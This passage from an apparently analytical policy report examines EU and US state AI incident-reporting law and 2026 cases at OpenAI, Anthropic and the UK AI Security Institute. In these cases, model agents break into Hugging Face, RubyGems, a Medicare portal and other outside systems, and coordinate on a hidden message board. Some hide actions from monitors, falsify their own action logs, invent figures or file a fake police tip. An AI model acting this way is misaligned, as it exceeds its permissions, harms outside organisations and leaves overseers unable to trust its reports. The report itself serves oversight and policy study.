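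For an unreleased successor, the duties depend partly on how the company built it. If engineers made it by further training the model already on sale, the Commission's approach would treat it as the same model, so the duties already apply. If it came from a new pre-training run, it is a new model. The company then has no duties for it until release under the narrow reading, but under the lifecycle reading it must give notice, assess risks and report incidents from the start.

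The lifecycle reading seems stronger for a successor that the company plans to release, because the narrow reading can't easily explain how a provider could owe notice before training ends. One could try to reconcile the two readings by saying that the provider must show on release day that it assessed risks during development. This works tolerably well for risk assessments but badly for incidents, because a report filed months after the incident is hardly "without undue delay".

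Neither reading clearly requires a report when a developer cancels a release. Suppose a successor model breaks into another company's computers during testing, and the developer then decides never to sell it. On the narrow reading, the developer never owed a report. On the lifecycle reading, it presumably owed one when the break-in happened, because it still planned to release the model. But a developer that hadn't yet decided whether to release the model could argue that it had no such plan.

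Pistillo takes Article 2(8) to exempt work on a model before anyone puts it to use, but not work that staff later do with it. On his view, Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was exempt testing, and the Act would have applied once staff in the EU began using the model. On the narrow reading, the Act wouldn't have applied until Anthropic supplied the model to someone outside the company in the EU. The reckless behaviour that appeared during internal use would have fallen under the Act on Pistillo's view but not on the narrow reading.

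The narrow reading is strongest for a model that a company uses only internally. Such a model has a lifecycle but never reaches the market in the ordinary sense. Under the guidelines, whether the Act covers it then depends on what it is used for. A model that runs part of a paid chatbot service is probably essential to a product. One that screens job applicants in Paris affects people's rights. Coverage is much more doubtful for a model that helps researchers design its successor, because the company could say that its researchers would have managed without it. People who study internal deployment also worry most about this use.

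A company such as Safe Superintelligence has an even easier argument, since it has no product on sale to which an internal process could be essential. The Act also requires some connection with the EU, so a model that staff use only in San Francisco might fall outside it. However, Pistillo notes that the Act covers a foreign system if someone uses its output in the EU. That output could include research results that a US developer shares with its European staff, but the provision applies to systems and not directly to models.

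On either reading, Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. The Act doesn't define the phrase, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes science from product development by scale and purpose. By that test, small models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour would be exempt, but a model that improves the company's training methods probably would not. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because some pure science happens on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and research with no product in view may later shape one.

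### What counts as a serious incident

Even when the Act clearly covers a model, there is a problem with the event that its provider must report. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it causes, even indirectly, one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
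- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is a lower bar than the states' catastrophic risk category, since one death is enough. But the definition still requires harm, so an escape that hurts nobody doesn't meet it.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* is the best guide to the Commission's interpretation, but it is only suggestive here because it covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and expressly excludes reports under Article 55. The draft takes a broad view of causes. "Unexpected system behaviour" can be a malfunction, and a system that misreads a scan can indirectly cause harm when a doctor relies on it. The draft is stricter about what harm counts. Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, so an AI agent that broke into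 a server, copied some files and left everything working would be hard to fit into that category.

The other difficulty is that Article 3(49) refers to systems, while Article 55 applies to providers of models. Taken literally, the Act requires a model provider to report an incident only if it involves an AI system. This may not matter much for most failures during internal use. The European Commission explains that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also be an AI system, so an agent's failure is also a system's failure. Stolen weights are a clearer gap, since the thief has copied a file and no system has malfunctioned. The mismatch also causes problems after release, because a model's developer may not hear of harm caused by a customer's system.

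### How the Code fills the gap

The Code's Commitment 9 asks signatories to track, document and report serious incidents over the whole lifecycle. It sets a deadline for each type of event, as Kodama and Chen summarise:

| Deadline | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted |
| 5 days | There has been a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying out of model weights |
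| 10 days | Someone has died |
| 15 days | People's health or fundamental rights, property or the environment has suffered serious harm |

Cybersecurity breaches are the important addition, because Article 3(49) doesn't list them. Kodama and Chen don't require a breach to cause further harm. A signatory whose unreleased model was stolen would have to tell the AI Office within five days, whereas the three state laws would make the theft reportable only after someone was hurt. The category should also cover a model that copies itself out of the company's computers, since the Code elsewhere treats this as an insider threat. It also covers cyberattacks, so an attack by a model during testing could qualify if the breach was serious.

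Kwon and Casper write that signatories must report such breaches "even if a model is never released". That is right for models the Act covers, which on the lifecycle reading include an abandoned successor. It doesn't settle the question for a purely internal model, because the Code can't extend the Act's scope.

The Code also has no equivalent of the states' deception category. If a model hid unauthorised changes from its developer and no harm or security breach followed, the developer might have to report it in California but probably not in the EU. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of their models, so they could describe the behaviour in a later model report, but no incident deadline would apply.

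The Commission has published a template for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists what the provider must include, to the best of its knowledge. The initial report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It also describes the provider's response and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. The provider then sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed.

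The final report must also describe related patterns from monitoring after release, which can include data on near misses. The AI Office therefore learns of near misses this way only as background to an incident that has already qualified for reporting. A model that has never been on the market may have no such monitoring data, although the company's internal logs could be just as informative.

Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with the EU's data protection rules, under which a company that reports a data breach doesn't automatically face a penalty, but it cautions that the principle is still unproven in practice. The assurance is weaker than a safe harbor because it doesn't prevent the Commission from investigating what the report reveals.

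### What signing the Code changes

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Safety and Security chapter and Meta has declined, but Article 55 binds all five. Signatories get a method of compliance that the Commission has accepted as adequate, with fixed deadlines and the explicit category for cybersecurity breaches. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own means of compliance are adequate, for instance by comparing its measures with those in the Code. The Commission has warned that such companies may receive more requests for information and model access.

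For incidents before release, signing the Code matters most when nobody has been hurt. If someone stole an unreleased model from a company that hadn't signed, the company could argue that it had nothing to report because Article 3(49) doesn't mention security breaches. The Commission might disagree, but it would have to rely on the Act's more general wording. Even if the company accepted that it had to report the theft, its deadline would be "without undue delay" instead of the Code's five days.

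The Act's enforcement framework became active on 2 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026). PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists the powers this gave the Commission, which can now demand information, evaluate models, require mitigation measures and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. A company could refuse to hand over records about a purely internal model and challenge the Commission's authority to ask for them. The EU's courts might then have to decide what recital 97 means.

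## OpenAI's incidents in 2026 and how they became known

A reporting duty can only work once someone has noticed an incident and understood what it was. Six cases at OpenAI between May and September 2026 give some idea of how long that takes and who tells the public when the developer doesn't. In each case, models that were in training, under test or in internal use went beyond the systems or permissions OpenAI had given them, mostly to get information or finish a task.

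The table gives five dates for each case. Some victims noticed an attack long before they learnt that OpenAI's agents were responsible, so those entries have two dates.

| Case | When it happened | OpenAI staff first saw signs | The victim knew | A government knew | The public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, a service for sharing code | From 11 May | Unknown | By 12 May; OpenAI's role by 11 September | Unknown | Attack on 12 May, from RubyGems; OpenAI's role on 11 September, from outside researchers |
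| German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | Unknown, but weeks before September | 2 June, as spam; OpenAI's role unknown | Unknown | 4 September, from outside researchers through Reuters |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September | 11 September (the victim was a government agency) | 24 September, from the Australian prime minister |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Related signs about 26 May; this attack on 19 July | By 13 July; OpenAI's role on 20 July | Law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI's role unknown | Attack on 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July, from OpenAI |
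| Long-horizon model in internal use | Unknown | Unknown | No outside victim known | Unknown | 20 July, from OpenAI |
| September training run | 20 September | Between 20 and 25 September | Unknown | Unknown | By 25 September, from OpenAI |

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to Dubach, a blogger who summarised the company's report, agents got into its production systems on 11 July and the company cut off their access on 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company didn't yet know whose agent it was.

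OpenAI didn't know about its role in the attack either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. It was asking, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in its research systems led staff to a cybersecurity evaluation that was still running. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files saved by the agents in that evaluation, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

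These dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which describes earlier signs fairly openly. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared internal software store as a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the same cybersecurity evaluation and to a message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The store crashed on 4 July, and the next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, reported a flaw to its supplier on 6 July and restarted the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

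OpenAI could therefore be said to have first seen signs on at least four different dates, spread over nearly eight weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the early signs as warnings that the company missed. OpenAI partly accepts this, writing that with hindsight some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. The warnings were less clear at the time, since nobody outside the company had reported any harm and staff were treating each episode as a fault to fix. But the on-call responders had identified the message board by 27 June, and the incident response leaders still hadn't grasped its importance on 6 July. So a company can have the relevant facts for some time before anyone with the authority to report them puts them together.

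In its first statement, OpenAI called the model that did most of the damage a "pre-release model", but its technical report describes the model as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. This could matter legally, because some duties may depend on whether a company plans to release a model.

### The cases that outsiders found

In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. They found thousands of posts on DseWiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They gave their findings to Reuters, which published the story on 4 September.

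Agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to the technology site tbreak. The researchers counted roughly 18,000 posts, and Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits. According to a timeline by the software developer Willison, a human moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting what looked like spam. Most of the edits came after that, in the week from 16 June. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June. If so, someone at the company knew by then, but the run could also have ended on its own.

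Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. A spokesperson replied that the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and wouldn't have belonged in a report on it, and that OpenAI had acted in good faith by working with outside experts. The company also denied a claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*.

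The point about Hugging Face is only partly convincing. OpenAI's technical report includes an episode from 26 May in which agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts, even though OpenAI describes it as unrelated to the July attack. Leaving out the wiki is still defensible, because the May episode at least involved the same victim. But this explains only why the wiki was missing from that report, and OpenAI could have published another one.

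Governments may have learnt of the wiki before the public did. The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report about it but won't say when, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. How well the EU's system worked depends a good deal on whether the company filed before or after the Reuters story.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers then kept finding more sites that agents had used. A researcher at the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, all used between May and July.

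The RubyGems case came out a week after the wiki case. RubyGems distributes packages of code written in the Ruby programming language. On 12 May a member of its security team announced a "major malicious attack", and the service stopped accepting new accounts for several days. On 11 September Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Their only evidence was the uploaded packages. Hundreds of these had "oai" in their names or author fields, and the agents had retrieved information in the same ways as the agents on the wiki, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*.

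OpenAI confirmed the incident but said its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks", according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. The researchers thought the agents had also tried to steal users' credentials. RubyGems found no evidence that any attempt had succeeded, but even with four months and its own records to work with, it couldn't determine whether AI agents had made the packages.

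The researchers understood from people at RubyGems that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible for the attack. Willison (2026) argues that either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face and wiki cases, or it found the attack and chose not to tell RubyGems. He thinks both are bad. The two possibilities call for different remedies, though, because a reporting deadline wouldn't help if a company hasn't looked for the attack.

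### Medicare

The Australian case has the best-documented dates, because the government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a day-by-day timeline. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

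OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, took the portal offline and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

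The government was also worried about publicity. On 18 September, the day after OpenAI's disclosure of six other incidents made the news in Australia, a minister's adviser asked whether the company would publish this one too. The agency's chief information security officer planned to ask OpenAI to make nothing public without mutual agreement. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at a press conference in New York on 24 September, two weeks after the government received the email. Two weeks seems reasonable for an agency that had to check the claim and secure its system, and OpenAI was responsible for most of the overall delay.

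OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI should have told the people affected much sooner. It had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. He said OpenAI had written to a generic inbox because staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

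Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify victims immediately, even with partial information. It had done so the week before, when it alerted the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. He said the company would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations. The admission carries some weight because a senior executive made it in public, but he made it after the government had already exposed the delay.

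### The cases OpenAI reported first

On 20 July, the day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that it had temporarily paused internal access to a separate model built for long tasks. The model had got around internal controls and, in another instance, disguised its actions from a monitor. OpenAI considered this less severe than the Hugging Face attack, but it is the sort of behaviour that the state laws' deception category covers. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the model's behaviour left no trace on other people's computers, so no victim or volunteer could have discovered it, and the public depended on OpenAI to describe it.

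On 20 September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot that it wasn't supposed to be able to reach, according to the Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's report. OpenAI stopped the run and had made the incident public by 25 September. It also paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, so the reason for it isn't entirely clear.

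Five days is by far the shortest gap in these cases between an event and OpenAI's own announcement of it. By then OpenAI had adopted a disclosure policy, which it published on 16 September together with reports on six more incidents. OpenAI promises to publish reports on simple cases within six business days and on those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer. The attacks on Hugging Face, RubyGems and Medicare all involved other organisations, so the fixed deadlines might not have applied to any of them.

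Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered some of the six incidents on 25 May, nearly four months before it published them. In one, a model used somebody else's exposed access key without permission, failed to find the earnings figures it was looking for and made some up. OpenAI found two others on 9 July and 9 August. These were minor compared with the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI wasn't required to publish them, but they suggest that slow disclosure wasn't limited to cases that needed a complicated investigation.

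### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. METR published the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the same day that OpenAI published its technical report.

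OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out what happened in May and the agents' takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The terms also excluded how the company had investigated the attack and what it planned to change. The alert of 27 June fell within the dates, but the investigators couldn't assess whether staff had handled it properly.

The investigators were free to describe these terms, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the rest of the report. METR wrote that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to run its analysis.

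OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 later joined the attack. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks by mistake. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

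The numbers are approximate. The team relied heavily on AI agents, which it described as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Its data also lacked some of the relevant activity. In about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, the agents being studied had falsified part of the record of their own actions, although only on a small scale.

OpenAI's technical report covers a much longer period, from the first file that agents left in the software store in April to the shutdown of the models in late July. It is the only source for most of the dates on which OpenAI's staff noticed something. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI hired, helped validate key findings. METR didn't see the technical report before publication, and checking it was outside the terms of the inquiry. Outsiders therefore have an independent account of what the agents did in July,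 but not of what the company knew in May and June.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organisational failures. METR acknowledged that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided more transcripts when the investigators pointed out gaps, though it did not have to. Even so, investigators cannot easily be fully independent of a company when they need its permission for the next inquiry.

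### How long, and how often

The public learnt of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack ten days after it began, but took between 14 and 18 weeks to learn of its role in the Medicare, wiki and RubyGems incidents. The Hugging Face wait was probably shorter because Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it, which gave OpenAI's investigators something to match their own evidence against.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the breach and then about four more to tell the victim. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second delay. The first depended on how closely OpenAI was monitoring its agents and when it decided to look back through old runs. The dates for the wiki and RubyGems cases are too incomplete to separate the two delays.

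These delays may not be typical, even for OpenAI. The table leaves out incidents that nobody has disclosed, and those may have had the longest delays. But the company may already have become faster at reporting incidents, as its notice to New South Wales suggests. The cases also aren't independent. The agents behind the RubyGems attack and the wiki posts seem to have been doing similar research tasks, and one retrospective review may turn up dozens of incidents at once.

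The table can't be used to estimate how common such events are, because it includes only cases that a victim noticed, a volunteer happened to find or OpenAI chose to publish. Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, so the six cases are a small part of the total. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

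Estimating a rate requires knowing how many runs the company examined as well as how many went wrong. The closest available figure is METR's count for July. If 700 of at least 20,000 agents joined the attack, the rate was at most 3.5 percent, but it can't be applied to ordinary internal use because these agents were working with reduced safeguards, many had impossible tasks, and they recruited one another. OpenAI may eventually be able to calculate a better rate from its retrospective review, which covers billions of runs and goes back to November 2025. The company cautioned that its six reports of 16 September didn't indicate how often such behaviour occurred, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

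## Incidents at Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking its own past tests on 23 July, starting with its cybersecurity evaluations. In these, a model tries to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden information. Staff saw signs that some models had reached the internet, and the company stopped all such evaluations that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

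According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found that six had led to a break-in. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, a research model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release broke into another company's application.

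The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. The evidence had been in Anthropic's stored transcripts for up to three months, and staff found it in about a day once they looked. US Representative Casar (2026) wrote to the company that nothing in its account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That criticism seems fair for the systems Anthropic had in the spring, and the company acknowledged that it would have found the problem sooner if it had monitored the evaluation logs as they came in.

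### What the first search missed

Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while collecting material for an outside inquiry by METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed. These recorded a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, about eight months after it happened.

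The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts from training, other kinds of evaluation and its hacking research team. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. Monitors that check a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated that claim as true. A review that relies on similar monitors to read another model's logs could miss the same kind of case. The review also requires that the company kept the transcripts. Anthropic says it generally stores them for its standard tests, but a developer that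 deleted its logs after a month could not have found a January incident in August.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developer intends. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they had arguably been reasonable in treating real targets as part of the exercise. In September the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. It now thought they had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When staff re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

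In the July account, the research model ended its attack on its own after identifying the target as real, which gave Anthropic some "cautious optimism". In most of the later re-runs it kept attacking, so the July result now looks less reassuring.

Reporting quickly can mislead officials. An official who had received only the July account would have concluded that the main problem was a badly configured test, and might not have asked about the model. But waiting until September would have left the affected organisations exposed for another six weeks. It seems better to report early and require a correction later, as the European Commission's template does with its updates every four weeks.

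### One run in 23,500

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 0.004 percent, or one in 23,500. Four of the six attacked the same company in the same exercise, so they can't be treated as independent failures. Counting those four as one incident gives three incidents, or one per 47,000 runs.

Neither figure is a base rate for internal use. The models in these runs had instructions to break into something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. An employee's coding assistant has no such instructions, and Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The rate across the 141,006 runs may not be right for cybersecurity evaluations either. A model could have reached the internet in all of those runs, but Anthropic has not said in how many the connection was actually open. If it was open in only a few, the rate among those would be much higher. Casar complained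 that the company hadn't fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered. Without that information, it is hard to apply the rate to anything else.

In the wider search, the incident rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Seven runs out of 481 million is about one in 69 million, while seven out of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts is about one in 1.3 million. The overall rate fell between July and September because Anthropic added a very large number of transcripts with less opportunity for this kind of failure, not because the models became safer.

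One in 23,500 isn't an upper bound either, because the first search missed an incident and looked only for break-ins during cybersecurity tests. It would not have counted a model that misled its supervisors, or one that damaged Anthropic's own systems during internal use. Later searches for less serious behaviour found more cases. News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, says OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which models did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. This count comes from unnamed sources. It includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the episodes aren't known to have caused harm. It can't be compared directly with Anthropic's six runs, but it suggests that the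 published break-ins are a small part of the problematic behaviour in the logs.

### Forms on real websites

After the search for severe incidents, Anthropic looked for cases in which a model had used real websites in unintended ways. It published the results on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the US. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, which responded by telling AI companies that such notice was not optional. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins and said they had "minimal real-world impact".

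In the best-known case, a model under test sent 20 visa applications to the State Department. The figure of 20 comes from a department spokesman, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Anthropic's post describes a model submitting a real government form several times but doesn't name the agency. The two accounts probably describe the same events, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

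The dates are also uncertain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who said the model submitted 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts both batches in 2026, as Hoefer does. The difference matters for judging how well Anthropic monitors its tests. According to the White House, the company discovered the incidents in late September 2026, so most of the applications went unnoticed for more than a year if they date from August 2025, or closer to a month if they date from August 2026.

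On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched "the description", although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police system flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

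Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A rule requiring companies to report within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by about six days. To shorten it further, Anthropic would have had to check its logs sooner. The model had been on sale since 2025, so a duty covering only unreleased models would not have applied, even though the incident happened in one of Anthropic's own tests.

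In another of the October cases, a researcher at the company was working with Mythos 5 when the model used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database that normally charges a fee. This is one of the few published examples of a model causing a problem for an outside organisation during an employee's ordinary work, the part of internal use that evaluations don't cover. The incident seems minor, though, and a company could reasonably treat it as a matter between itself and the agency.

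These cases show that a review's findings depend on what staff look for. In its September account, Anthropic reported that its search of 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins. That may still be true, but readers could easily have concluded that there was nothing else to find, and a list of new cases followed a month later. A regulator receiving the results of a log review would need to know the search criteria as well as the number of incidents.

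Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably detects this behaviour. That should reduce incidents, but it makes the tests less realistic. Some tests had internet access so that staff could see how a model handles real tasks.

### Tests that a contractor built

Irregular, a company that builds and helps run security tests for AI developers, built the evaluations in which all four of Anthropic's break-ins happened. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access. Neither company knew this until Anthropic's review in July. Irregular was also the outside evaluator in cases at Meta and Google.

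It isn't obvious whether the developer or the contractor should report an incident like this. The developer owns the model and probably understands its behaviour best. The contractor built the test environment and may be better placed to notice a machine connecting to places it shouldn't. Anthropic wrote that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Casar asked whether anyone at either company had seen unusual traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for checking the network logs. He said Anthropic's reply had not addressed this.

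Anthropic did the reporting. It contacted the affected organisations and Irregular on the same day, published an account of the incident and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This worked because Anthropic had found the problem. If Irregular had found it first, it would have had to decide whether to tell its client, the victims or a government, and its contract might have limited its choice. Each company could also have assumed that the other would report it.

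An evaluator with several clients could notice a pattern that none of them would see alone. If it found a fault in one client's test environment, it could warn other clients that might have the same fault before they discovered it themselves. But developers pay evaluators partly to keep information about unreleased models confidential. If only developers have a duty to report, a government learns what the evaluator knows only when a client passes it on.

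Anthropic has now set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking. It has also agreed to a much broader investigation by METR than OpenAI allowed. METR will have an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews with employees who may share confidential information. This could help establish what each company knew and when, although Anthropic could have refused the investigation.

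### Tests inside a government body

Between 25 and 28 July, Mythos 5 took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during test runs by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. AISI reported the incident on 4 August, a week after the last run.

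AISI had intended the model to be online, so it didn't escape, but it went beyond what the testers had authorised it to do there. A rule that required reports only of containment failures could miss this incident, depending on whether it defined containment by individual websites or by the internet as a whole. The same problem applies to some of the October cases at Anthropic.

A reporting duty on developers would not have covered AISI either, because AISI was testing another organisation's model. Anthropic could have reported the incident only after AISI told it what had happened. The UK government knew from the start, but only because one of its own bodies was running the test. Officials in California, where Anthropic is based, would have had to learn of the incident from AISI, Anthropic or the news.

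The timing also suggests that warnings between testers might be as useful as reports to a regulator. Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days before AISI's runs began, and by 24 July it knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test. In its public account, Anthropic says it notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but does not mention notifying other groups that were testing the same model. An early warning might not have changed what the model did, but AISI could have watched the runs more closely or postponed them.

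## Whether the state and EU laws applied to these incidents

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act were the only laws of this kind in force when the incidents happened. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 had not yet taken effect, but they use the same four categories of critical safety incident as California. An event below California's threshold in 2026 would therefore probably be below the threshold in all three states from 2027.

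### The Hugging Face breach under SB 53

Soon after OpenAI announced its role in the breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026) analysed the law in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Both work at the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation. They ruled out three of the four categories because those require actual harm, from bodily injury up to mass casualties. They then examined each element of the remaining category, deception of the developer.

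One requirement is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought it could be argued that they had, since they got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its evaluation with stolen information. Another view is that the agents simply used every available means of solving the task. In July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

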